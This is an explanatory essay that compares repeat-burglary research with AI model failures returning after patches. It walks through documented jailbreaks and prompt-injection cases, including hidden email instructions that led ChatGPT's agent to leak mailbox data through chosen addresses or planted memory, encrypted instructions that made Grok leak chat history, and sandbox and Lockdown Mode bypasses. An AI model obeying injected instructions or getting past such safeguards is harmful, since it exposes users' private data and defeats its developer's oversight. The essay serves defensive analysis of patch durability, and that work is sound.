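# Why patched AI model failures come back, and what research on repeat victimization says about fixing them

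## Repeat victimization and returning model failures: the basic ideas

A house that has been burgled is more likely to be burgled again, and nearby houses are also at higher risk for a while. Criminologists call this pattern repeat victimization and have studied it since the 1970s. Police forces have used it to decide which homes to protect and when. Companies that develop AI models have a similar problem when they block a way of making a model misbehave and the misbehavior returns, through the same attack or a slightly altered one. The burglary research is relevant to this problem to the extent that models fail again for the same reasons that houses are burgled again.

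In *Preventing repeat and near repeat crime concentrations*, the criminologists Farrell and Pease (2017) give the example of burglars who force a house's rear door and leave with cash, jewelry and portable electronics. The household now faces a higher risk of a second burglary quite soon, because the burglars know the way in, the layout and how little trouble they met. Much of that knowledge also applies to the house next door if it has a similar plan.

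A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a user writes a role-play text that gets a chatbot to answer forbidden questions, and other users copy it from a website. The developer trains a filter to recognize it, and the text stops working. Months later, users are sharing other texts, and the filter misses some of them. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this decline on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023. A filter they trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. The people who wrote those jailbreaks had never encountered the filter, so the decline came from ordinary change in the attacks rather than attempts to evade it.

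### Repeats, near repeats, flags and boosts

Pease (1998), in *Repeat Victimisation*, quotes the British Home Office's definition of repeat victimization, which covers any person or place that "suffers from more than one incident over a specified period of time". For most purposes, a narrower definition works better, in which the same target suffers the same kind of offense again within a stated period. Pease also recommends counting only offenses of the same type. In British surveys from 1982 to 1992, the 2 percent of people who suffered the most property crime suffered 41 percent of all of it, though Pease warns that such figures depend on the counting conventions.

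A near repeat is an offense against a target close to a recent victim, soon after the first offense. For burglary, the raised risk usually extends one to two blocks and lasts from a few days to a week, according to *Translating “Near Repeat” Theory into a Geospatial Police Strategy* (2014), a project description from NIJ, the research institute of the US Department of Justice. Closeness can also mean similarity. *Preventing Repeat Victimization* (Grove, Farrell and colleagues, 2012) describes near repeats as similar crimes against similar targets, often but not always nearby. One burglar told interviewers that a major chain's new petrol stations all had the same floor plan, so burgling one had taught him how to burgle any of them. Pease calls such cases "virtual repeats".

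There are two accounts of why the same targets are victimized again. The flag account is that they had a lasting weakness or attraction from the start. A handsome house without visible security on the edge of a poor area draws burglars year after year, and the first burglary only flags a risk that already existed. The boost account is that the first offense itself raises the risk, because offenders learn from it and return or tell others. Pease compares the two to explanations of why a sports team lost its second match. If the team is poor (flag), the coach needs new players. If the first defeat destroyed its confidence (boost), the coach should rebuild that confidence.

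Much of the support for the boost account comes from interviews with offenders. "It was so easy I went back ten days later," one armed robber told researchers. In other interviews, almost half of the burglars said they had gone to a house because other offenders had told them about burgling it. These interviews include only offenders whom the police caught, and a burglar cannot know who else burgled the same house. Researchers have also used statistical models of victim surveys to try to separate the two accounts, and have found some evidence for both.

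Pease adds that the boost works only as long as the offender finds on the second visit what was there on the first, so changing the target ("target hardening", for example with better locks) offsets it. The Kirkholt project, a burglary-prevention scheme near Manchester, built on this idea. A poor repair, such as the cornflake packet Pease mentions in a broken window, can leave the house easier to enter than before.

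When such schemes block offenders, some move to another target, time, place or method. Critics point to this displacement, but in the research that Pease reviews, it never cancels the whole gain.

### Jailbreaks, injections and patches

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in content that a model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. If the model follows them, the user is among the victims.

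Piet and colleagues divide a malicious prompt into an exploit, which defeats the safeguard, and a payload, which is the harmful request. A universal jailbreak is worth sharing because its exploit can work with any payload. One of their detectors separates the suspected exploit from the payload, attaches the exploit to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. Training a model to refuse one payload does not stop the exploit from working with another.

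A patch is any change meant to stop a known failure, and developers can make one in several places. They can train the model further to change its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Retraining a large model takes so much time and money that its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. For this reason, Piet and colleagues prefer filters, which are separate programs that read the prompt before the model does, or the answer before the user does. Developers can update filters far more often. Product rules restrict what can happen whatever the text contains. For example, an agent may need a person's approval before it sends an email. Finally, developers can change the system's design so that the attack's path no longer exists, for instance by separating the component that reads strangers' messages from the one that can make payments.

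Developers often turn to the last option late. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) documents a series of security fixes to n8n, an AI workflow product, for failures in its software rather than in a model's refusals. Each early fix stopped the bypass it addressed, but a new bypass followed because the product tried to contain hostile code by listing what the code must not include. The final patch blocked known dangerous names and removed a step in which the product evaluated the same input twice.

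A failure can return after a patch as a variant or a regression. A variant is a changed attack that uses the same underlying weakness. A regression occurs when a later change to the system undoes the fix. Variants remain possible until someone removes the root cause, which is the property of the system that must change for the whole family of attacks to stop working. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when attackers design or adjust it with knowledge of the defense it faces.

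### A comparison by inference

As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply repeat-victimization research to jailbreaks or other AI model failures. The comparison is an inference, and each claim carried over from burglary to models needs its own support from AI or software security.

Existing research applies repeat victimization to cybercrime and criminology to AI, but leaves a gap between the two. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (2019) applies the ideas of repeat and near-repeat victimization to cybercrime in general. Farrell and Pease summarize a 2004 study of 6,684 computer sites, 27 percent of which had suffered at least three attacks; repeat attacks were most likely in the first week. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2026) studies repeat cybercrime against British businesses. The victims in all of this work are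 people, firms or networks. Criminologists who write about AI have mostly treated it as the offender. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) asks whether theories of human crime can explain what AI agents do to one another and to people, and *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracks rule-breaking across 44 model versions as if each version were a stage in a criminal career.

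The closest thing to a direct test is *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzed 563,349 attack records from the game Tensor Trust. Players wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account, and wrote messages to try to get past the models guarding other players' accounts. Each player could read every attack on their own account. The study draws on a related branch of criminology, research about victims who become offenders, but its data show attacks recurring before and after repairs. The data are from 2023 and early 2024 and involve models much weaker than current ones.

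With that caution, the terms line up roughly as follows.

| In burglary | In AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The house | A model, a product or one safeguarded behavior | A house has obvious edges; a safeguarded behavior does not |
| The way in | The exploit | One exploit may open many models |
| What the burglar takes | The harmful answer or action that the payload requests | The developer may lose nothing; the harm can fall on others |
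| A repeat at the same house | Another successful attack of the same kind on the same target | The attacker is often someone new |
| A near repeat next door | A variant on the same system, or the same attack on a sibling model or another company's model | No map gives the distance |
| Flag: a lasting weakness or attraction | A property of the system that many attacks can use | The weakness may come from training methods that many companies share |
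| Boost: offenders learn and return or tell others | Attackers reuse, adapt and publish what worked | Publication replaces word of mouth |
| Target hardening | A patch | A patch may also block harmless requests |
| Displacement | A move to another exploit, product or model | Switching costs an attacker very little |

### Choosing the target changes the count

The first row of the table doesn't show that the number of repeats depends on what counts as a target. Suppose a company runs one model in both a chat product and a coding assistant. In January an exploit gets the chat product to write malware, and the company patches it. In February a reworded exploit gets the coding assistant to write malware. In March another rewording gets the chat product to write phishing emails. Counting by model gives two repeats. Counting by product gives one, in March, and counting by safeguarded behavior gives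 one, in February. If each behavior in each product is a separate target, there are no repeats.

Criminologists also have to decide what unit to count as the victim. If two branches of one store are each burgled once, they count as one repeat victim when the unit is the owner, but as two first-time victims when it is the branch. Pease prefers the branch, on the principle that definitions should follow from purposes, and illustrates the principle with a multi-storey car park. If thieves target one car wherever it is parked, the unit to protect is the car. If they target whichever car is in a certain bay, it is the bay. If only the whole floor shows a high risk, it is the floor, unless the area is too large to guard. Applied to models, this principle would mean choosing the smallest unit that keeps failing and that a patch can change. Malware requests that succeed across all of a company's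 products suggest that this unit is the weights or a shared filter, while failures of every kind in one product suggest that it is that product's design.

In software security, the measured rate of recurrence depends heavily on how recurrence is defined. *X.js* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in packages for the Node.js programming platform, counts a security advisory as a recurrence when it concerns the same package and the same class of weakness as an earlier one, in a version released after a patch that blocked the earlier attack. By that definition, 125 of the 278 advisories in 2026, or 45 percent, were recurrences, and a single AI agent package, openclaw, accounted for 50 of them. The flaws may be in quite different parts of the code, so a count of returning bugs, rather than returning classes of bug, would be lower by an unknown amount.

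### Where the comparison breaks

A patch to a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's own servers, protects every copy at once, whereas a new lock protects only one house. The remaining risks are variants of the failure, sibling models, and later updates that undo the fix, which also reach every copy at once. The advantage disappears with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot update copies that others already run. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports on the wider problem. The advantage also shrinks where customers write their own safeguards on top of a hosted model, which is fairly similar to separate houses having separate locks. Tensor Trust worked this way, and Chen and colleagues note that one player's repair did not protect other accounts from a copied attack.

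Attackers of AI models have a similar advantage of scale. Burglars pass tips to acquaintances, and most repeat burglaries seem to be committed by the same people; Pease's crude estimate for repeated crime in general is about 75 percent. But a jailbreak on a public website is available to anyone who looks. JailbreakChat, one of the sources that Piet and colleagues used, ranked its entries by users' votes, so a newcomer could start with the most popular. When an attack returns, then, that is poor evidence that the same attacker is behind it, and banning the first attacker's account removes little of the boost. The timing also differs from burglary, because the dangerous period begins when the attack becomes public, which may be well after the first incident or before the developer knows of any.

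Within a week, Tensor Trust players had tried on someone else 10.0 percent of the attacks that had broken their own defenses, compared with 0.03 percent of similar attacks that had circulated without reaching them. Most of this reuse came within a day. Players did not receive attacks at random, so the gap is an association and does not establish cause, but it remained in comparisons of the same attack text between players it had succeeded against and players it had failed against.

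Attacking a model also takes little effort, because software can make a thousand attempts, whereas a burglar risks arrest at every house. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 63 percent when *p* is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can do better than this. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that injecting adversarial text could turn slow, polynomial growth in attack success into exponential growth as the number of sampled answers rose. One success after a patch is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it took. Burglary researchers can usually rely on counts of incidents per house and period, but researchers studying model failures also need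 a success rate per attempt.

Another reason to record failed attempts is that they can predict successful ones. Pease counts attempted burglaries for this reason. In Tensor Trust, the game scored an attack as a failure if the reply began with the winning phrase but continued past it. In 58 percent of those cases, the same attacker broke into the same account within the hour. The developer of a hosted model can log every attempt, whereas police hear of only about 40 percent of the crimes against one-time victims and an even smaller share of those against people victimized six times. Recognizing which attempts succeeded is a separate difficulty for the developer.

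The hardest gap to close is the lack of an agreed measure of the distance between two attacks on a model. Burglary researchers can use streets and days, but the obvious candidates for attacks (similar wording, the same technique, the same internal weakness) can give different results. Chen and colleagues used wording. They broke each text into overlapping five-character fragments and divided the number of fragments that two texts shared by the number found in either text. A text joined a family if it scored at least 0.6 against the family's first member. This produced 121,226 families, compared with 98,695 at a looser threshold of 0.5 and 163,976 at a stricter one of 0.8. A research assistant read 30 pairs that were separated at 0.6 but joined at 0.5. All 30 looked like edited copies, and 73 percent relied on the same technique.

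The threshold also changed the measured effect of a repair. After players changed their defenses, the success rate of attacks from the family that had broken them fell by 24.5 percentage points more than it did against other defenders. The difference was 16.5 points with looser families, 37.8 with stricter ones, and 47.4 for exact copies of the original text. These figures come from different sets of incidents, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a patch protects best against the attack that prompted it and less well as the wording changes. A developer who reports only the exact-copy figure will make the repair look about twice as effective as one who reports the 24.5-point family figure.

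## Reconstructing a failure's history: documented cases of patch and return

The Tensor Trust figures come from a complete log with a timestamp for every attack and every change of defense. Outsiders have no such log for a commercial AI product. To judge whether a patch held, they have to reconstruct the flaw's history from researchers' disclosure pages, company announcements and press reports, which often differ on when the company fixed the flaw or what it changed.

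A useful case history records what someone reported and when, which steps of the attack the patch blocked and left open, and how long the failure took to return. It also classifies the return, most reliably by repeating the original attack, unchanged, on the patched system. If only an altered version gets through the same weakness, the return is a variant. If the original works again because a later update removed the fix, the return is a regression. If no update explains it, the patch was incomplete, and the return counts as the same attack. If the company released no patch between the two reports, there is no return to count. A second failure unrelated to the first weakness is a separate failure, though it can still be a near repeat if it affects a neighboring part of the product.

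### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode in which the model spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their email. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how a single email with hidden instructions could make the agent leak personal details from a user's mailbox, even if the user never opened the email. While researching something else, the agent read the instructions, collected personal details from other emails, added them to a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address, which sent the details to the server. All of this happened on OpenAI's computers, so the victim's employer had no traffic to inspect.

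The history starts before ShadowLeak. In earlier attacks of this kind, data leaked when the user's own screen loaded an image from the attacker's site. OpenAI had a check that limited which sites these images could come from, and it improved that check after the security company Tenable sent it a report on April 15, 2025, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the Deep Research agent could open by itself. ShadowLeak was therefore arguably already a near repeat, since the same kind of leak had moved to a neighboring feature that the existing protection did not cover.

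Press accounts differ on when OpenAI patched ShadowLeak. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) puts the patch in early August, while Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* mentions only September 3. Radware's own timeline accounts for both dates. Its researchers reported the flaw on June 18, 2025 through Bugcrowd, a service that passes such reports to companies. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3. Users were therefore exposed for about seven weeks between the report and the August fix.

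According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the fix let ChatGPT open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer attach the stolen details. Radware does not date this rule, so matching it to the August fix is an inference. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a repost of an article from the news site Ars Technica, supports the match by describing OpenAI's measures as a response to ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent as a bypass that revived the ShadowLeak attack.

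The fix left most of the attack's path open. The agent still read strangers' emails alongside private ones, could still mistake text in them for instructions (a weakness nobody knows how to remove completely), and could still open the addresses they contained. In ZombieAgent, the attacker supplied fixed addresses in advance, and the agent leaked the data through which ones it opened and in what order. The rule didn't block this because the agent never altered an address.

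The rule could not have been enough, because an agent can also leak information through its choice among fixed addresses. If it chooses freely among *k* of them, each request can convey up to log₂ *k* bits, or five bits when there are 32 addresses. Forbidding the agent to write its own addresses slows the leak by reducing how much each request can carry, but the leak stops only when an outsider can learn nothing from the agent's choices.

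Radware got around a second safeguard in a similar way. ChatGPT can keep notes about a user in a long-term memory, and an attacker who plants instructions there can affect every later conversation. OpenAI had tried to prevent this by blocking the memory in any chat that had already used a connected service such as email. The researchers found that a chat could still use the memory first and a connected service afterward. This let them make the leak persist across chats. They also altered a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice.

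The August patch held for at most about seven or eight weeks. Radware reported ZombieAgent on September 26, 23 days after OpenAI marked ShadowLeak resolved. The bypass may have worked from the day the fix went in, so both intervals are upper limits on how long the protection lasted. For attackers other than Radware, a better starting date is September 18, when Radware (2025) made ShadowLeak public, only eight days before the variant was reported.

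The second repair took longer. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on September 30 and passed it to OpenAI, then contacted the company again on October 28 after Radware asked for an update. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16, 81 days after the first report. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* also gives December 16 as the date of the fix. The public learned of the flaw on January 8, 2026.

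ZombieAgent is a variant because it used the weakness that the patch left in place and did not need the step that the patch blocked. It is also a repeat if the target is ChatGPT, but a near repeat if the target is the Deep Research feature, because ShadowLeak affected Deep Research and ZombieAgent affected ChatGPT more widely.

The case fits the boost account fairly well. Zvika Babo, who reported ZombieAgent, had co-led the ShadowLeak research, and Radware (2026) says the team used techniques it had learned from the earlier attack, much as a burglar goes back to a house because he knows it. But the weakness had been there throughout, which fits the flag account, and one case is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

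Sources also conflict on whether anyone suffered a real theft. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, claims that thefts had already occurred. Radware's technical account describes only demonstrations. Its press release quotes an executive who warns of a blind spot "that attackers are already exploiting", but the release's legal notice lists that remark among its forward-looking statements, which companies use for expectations rather than established facts. Taken together, the sources suggest that researchers demonstrated the attack but nobody has documented a victim.

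OpenAI then restricted which addresses the agent could open. Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that links from emails would open only if they appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied them. An attacker's newly created addresses would fail that test. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) discusses the general problem, and its *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a system that detects when information from the conversation is about to reach a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This check targets the harm more directly than a rule about how the agent may write addresses. Hostile text can still reach the model, however, so the most likely next failure was a leak that did not involve opening a web address.

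### Later leaks from ChatGPT

Researchers at the security company Check Point found a leak of that kind in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), one malicious prompt could send a user's messages and files out through the system that computers use to look up websites by name, which the isolation did not cover. OpenAI fixed the flaw on February 20, 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously. This is a separate failure, because removing the rules about web addresses would not have caused it.

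A week before that fix, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts what the product can do instead of checking what passes through it. The setting turns off features such as Deep Research and live connections to other services, and it limits browsing to stored copies of pages so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the release to February 13, 2026 for business and institutional plans and to June 4 for personal accounts. Some reports give only the June date, and counting from then would understate how long the setting had remained effective by almost four months.

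On November 5, Check Point disclosed a way to bypass ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT could display small web pages inside a conversation, in a sandbox meant to stop them from contacting other sites. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that OpenAI had intercepted direct attempts to open a new window from such a page but had left the permission to open windows in place. The researchers found another way to use that permission, and the sandbox's restrictions did not apply to the window they opened. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18.

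The Ukrainian news site InternetUA adds in *У ChatGPT знайшли спосіб обходити захист і викрадати історію листування* (2026) that OpenAI had introduced the page preview in February 2026, the same month as Lockdown Mode. On the web a user had to click on the preview, but in an older desktop application the window could open without a click. OpenAI had closed several ways for data to leave the product and added a new one within weeks. Checking Lockdown Mode against the features that existed when OpenAI designed it might not have revealed the problem, so every new feature that can make outside connections would need its own check.

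The bypass used a new flaw. Nothing suggests that OpenAI had previously patched this use of windows and then lost the patch, and the attack did not depend on the weakness in ZombieAgent. But for someone concerned about private data leaving ChatGPT, it belongs to the same series and is therefore a near repeat. The preview component also had another flaw. In late October, researchers at Parameter Labs described how a shared ChatGPT link could let an attacker take over the account of a user who previewed its contents. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were different vulnerabilities in one component. Police might call that component a hot spot, and a developer would have good reason to examine all of it, not only the two reported flaws.

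### The persona prompts of 2022 and 2023

The best-known early jailbreaks have a much less precise history. In late 2022, ChatGPT users began to share prompts that told the model to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character who had no rules. When a version stopped working, someone posted a new one, often with a higher number, and later versions added features such as a pretend penalty for refusing. By the test above, these are variants, because the wording changed but the model still had the same weakness of following a character's rules instead of its developer's.

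Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *“Do Anything Now”*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The owners of 28 accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, which is good evidence that the same attackers were learning. Five prompts succeeded 95 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, and the earliest of these prompts had been online for more than 240 days.

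A prompt that still works after eight months may have returned after a fix, or it may just as well have worked all along. OpenAI did not generally announce which prompts it had acted against, so users judged from their own attempts. Because a model that refuses once may comply on the next try, some of what users described as a patch and return may have been chance. The persona prompts show that attackers revised their work over months, but they are not enough to estimate how long any particular patch lasted.

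### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that sent requests on some risky topics to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the filters would trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

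Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws found with the technique as minor, already known, and discoverable by other public models. After further tests, the company reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which every model in Anthropic's comparison could do too. These are the developer's judgments about its own product, made while it was trying to get a ban lifted, although outsiders can check the claim about other models.

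The patch was a new filter aimed at the reported behavior. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocked the specific technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day. Like the exact-copy figure in Tensor Trust, the 99 percent figure does not measure how well the filter blocks a reworded technique. Anthropic also published the figure before users regained access, so it predates any public attacks on the patch.

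Anthropic expected further jailbreaks. It had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a technique that got past them would often unlock only those requests. The company judged that the Amazon technique was of this kind. A universal jailbreak would be far more serious, but nobody had reported one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal has four criteria: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others can find it. A case history could use the same scale to compare a return with the original failure. If a bypass comes back but now needs an expert and many attempts, the patch has still made the attack harder, and recording only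 "returned" would hide that.

### Grok in 2025 and 2026

Two failures of one product that happen close together can look like a return even if their causes differ. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorization. The company promised to publish those instructions, tighten the review of changes and monitor the bot around the clock. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had left obsolete instructions active for 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, some of which were extremist.

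On that account, the immediate cause of the first failure was an unauthorized edit, and that of the second was a faulty software update. The reappearance of obsolete code resembles a regression, but it did not undo anything xAI had done in May, so it does not meet the definition. In both cases, though, changed instructions reached the public before anyone at the company noticed their effect on the bot's behavior. The two incidents count as one failure that returned if the root cause is "weak testing of changes to the instructions", but as separate failures if it is "unauthorized edits".

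We would need to know whether the July update passed through the review that xAI had promised. If it did, the review was inadequate. If it took a route that the review did not cover, the May repair had protected only one of the ways to change the bot. Anyone writing such a history should state the suspected weakness after the first failure, before the second can influence how it is described. A description as broad as "the bot said something unacceptable" would make any two failures count as a repeat.

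Grok's later data leak is a simpler problem. Researchers at the security company Adversa AI hid instructions for the model in encrypted text on a web page. Filters could not read the text, but Grok could decrypt it with its own code-running tool and then treated the result as trustworthy. Asking Grok to summarize the page could leak a user's chat history. Adversa told xAI on June 3, 2026 and followed up in August, according to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026). Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that the attack still worked on August 19, 77 days after the first report. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) also describes the leak as open, but both it and The AI Downside's article rely on Adversa's work, so neither is an independent test.

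Without a patch, the August success was the original failure continuing. Counting it as a recurrence would confuse slow repair with poor repair, which call for different remedies. Chance can also make an unpatched flaw seem to disappear and return. Adversa's attack succeeded in roughly 40 percent of about 20 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried the attack five times would fail every time in about 8 percent of cases (0.6⁵). They might conclude that xAI had fixed the flaw, and then mistake the next success for a recurrence.

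The same technique got Google's Gemini to produce content it normally refuses. Adversa's success rate on Gemini fell sharply between June and August but did not reach zero. Google may have patched the flaw, or a general update may have made the model more resistant. Either way, the remaining successes are best treated as the same attack getting past an incomplete fix.

### The cases coded together

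The table pairs each failure with the one that followed it and classifies every pair by the same test. The classification depends on how the third column describes the weakness. With a broader description, several failures classified as separate would count as variants.

| Earlier failure or safeguard | Later failure | What remained open | Classification | Known effect of the later failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
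| ShadowLeak, fixed early August 2025 | ZombieAgent, reported September 26, 2025 | The agent still opened addresses from strangers' emails | Variant | Demonstrations only |
| ZombieAgent, fixed December 16, 2025 | Leak from the code environment, fixed February 20, 2026 | A channel that rules on web addresses did not cover | Separate failure; near repeat | No evidence of malicious use |
| Lockdown Mode, introduced February 13, 2026 | Bypass, fixed September 18, 2026 | Permission for page previews to open windows | Separate failure; near repeat | Demonstrations only |
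| Lockdown Mode bypass | Account takeover through a shared link, disclosed October 2026 | Another flaw in the page preview | Separate failure; near repeat | Demonstrations only |
| A persona prompt, 2022–2023 | The next version | The model still followed a character's rules | Mostly variants; some perhaps never fixed | Wide use by ordinary users |
| Fable 5 bypass, new filter by June 30, 2026 | None by July 1, 2026 | Other techniques | No return in the period covered | None |
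| Grok's May 2025 posts | Grok's July 2025 posts | Other ways to change the bot's instructions | Separate failure; shared cause possible | Offensive posts in public |
| Grok data leak, reported June 3, 2026 | Same attack, August 19, 2026 | The whole path | Never fixed | Demonstrations only |
| Gemini bypass, June 2026 | Same attack, August 2026 | Part of the path | Same attack; incomplete fix | Demonstrations only |

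None of these pairs is a confirmed regression, but that may reflect how outsiders find flaws more than how often updates undo earlier fixes. Researchers get more attention for a new bypass than for repeating an old one, and only the developer can easily see that an update has removed a fix.

The table also cannot show how often patches fail, because most of these cases became public when a protection failed. Suppose a company makes 100 patches and attackers get past 10 of them. If all 10 failures become public but only 5 percent of the successful patches do, the public record will contain 10 failures and between 4 and 5 successes. A reader counting those cases would conclude that about 69 percent of patches fail, when the true figure is 10 percent.

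The leak from ChatGPT's code environment shows how cases can go missing from the record. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Check Point it had already found the underlying problem. If Check Point hadn't found it too, the flaw and its repair might never have become public. Fable 5 entered the record through a government order instead, which is partly why the table contains a patch with no known return.

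Which cases get documented also depends on who looks for flaws and where. Radware, Check Point and Adversa sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicize flaws and to test the most widely used systems. Researchers tend to return to products they have already broken, as Radware did. Four of the nine pairs involve recent versions of ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT fails more often than its competitors. Police statistics are skewed in the same way when officers patrol one street more than others.

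Delays in publication hide some of the newest failures. Radware announced ZombieAgent 23 days after the fix, and Check Point waited 48 days after OpenAI repaired the Lockdown Mode flaw. When researchers don't disclose flaws until they are fixed, a recent patch can look more durable than it is. A developer can avoid most of these distortions by tracking all of its own patches for the same length of time, whether or not anyone publicizes a bypass.

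## Measuring recurrence and telling a lasting weakness from attackers' learning

A company that safeguards hundreds of behaviors will see some fail twice by chance, even if none is weaker than the rest and attackers learn nothing. To measure recurrence, the company first needs to know how many repeats to expect by chance, so it can compare that number with the repeats it actually saw.

### The chance baseline

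Forrester, Chatterton and Pease (1988), in *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale*, compared the rate of repeat burglary with the rate expected by chance on an estate of about 2,280 homes. Suppose burglars break into 2 houses in 10 in a year. If every house runs the same risk and a first burglary doesn't change it, they should break into 2 in 10 of the burgled houses again, so 4 houses in 100 would have two burglaries (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). On Kirkholt in 1986, the chance of a second burglary was about four times what this calculation predicts. In national surveys from 1982 and 1984, it was three to four times the prediction.

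The 4 percent baseline counts repeat burglaries over a full year after each house's first burglary. In a count that stops on December 31, a house burgled in October has less than three months left. If burglaries happen at random and at a constant rate, only about 2 in 100 burgled houses should be burgled again within the same calendar year. Comparing a calendar-year count with the 4 percent baseline would therefore understate how far an estate's repeat burglaries exceeded chance.

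The look-back period matters just as much. Nearly half of the homes burgled in December 1986 had already been burgled that year. If burglars chose homes at random and hit 20% of them each year, that share would be a little under 20%. Among homes burgled in January, the share would have been close to zero at any level of risk, because the year had hardly begun.

The same comparison works on a log of model failures. Suppose a company runs one fixed set of attacks against 400 safeguarded behaviors in each of two quarters. In the first quarter, 60 behaviors fail, or 15 percent. If the overall rate stays at 15 percent and all the behaviors are equally weak, 9 of those 60 should fail again in the second quarter. If 27 do, failures recur at three times the rate expected by chance.

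In practice, the company would probably test those 60 behaviors harder after they failed. With three times as many independent attacks, each would have a 39 percent chance of failing again (1 − 0.85³), even if it were no weaker than the other behaviors. That would produce about 23 of the 27 repeats. The comparison is fair only if the company holds the number of attacks constant or adjusts for it.

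Records can also miss repeats. Burglary victims on the Kirkholt estate probably moved away sooner than other tenants, and the researchers could not count burglaries that a home had suffered under earlier tenants. A developer undercounts repeats in the same way when it retires a product soon after a failure or starts a new log with each model.

The definition of a variant affects both the number of repeats observed and the number expected by chance. Suppose that only 12 of the 27 second failures used the weakness behind the first one. The right baseline for those 12 is the rate at which that weakness breaks behaviors it has not broken before. The earlier figure of 9 expected failures doesn't apply, because it comes from a 15 percent rate that covers failures of every kind. If the rate for that weakness is 4 percent, chance predicts 2.4 repeats, and 12 is five times as many. The narrower definition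 reduces the count of repeats by more than half but raises the estimate of recurrence from three times chance to five.

The analysis is therefore worth repeating under several definitions. *Measuring Recurrent Victimization* (2026) did this with the Crime Survey for England and Wales, and mental health conditions were the strongest correlate of recurrent victimization under every approach. A developer could be similarly confident that one product fails repeatedly if the finding held under both strict and loose definitions of an attack family.

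### Unequal weakness without any learning

A recurrence rate of four times chance shows that failures concentrate on certain targets, but not why. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 safeguarded behaviors, 900 each have a 2 percent probability of failing in any month, and 100 each have a 30 percent probability. These probabilities never change, nobody patches anything, and no attacker learns from a success.

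In a typical month 48 behaviors fail, 30 from the weak group and 18 from the strong group, so the average risk is 4.8 percent. The following month, about 9 of the 30 and 0.4 of the 18 fail again. The risk after a failure is therefore 19.5 percent, four times the average, even though no behavior's own risk has changed.

The risk also seems to fall over time. Weak behaviors usually fail again within a few months, so the ones that go six months without failing are mostly strong. By then the risk is down to 7.1 percent.

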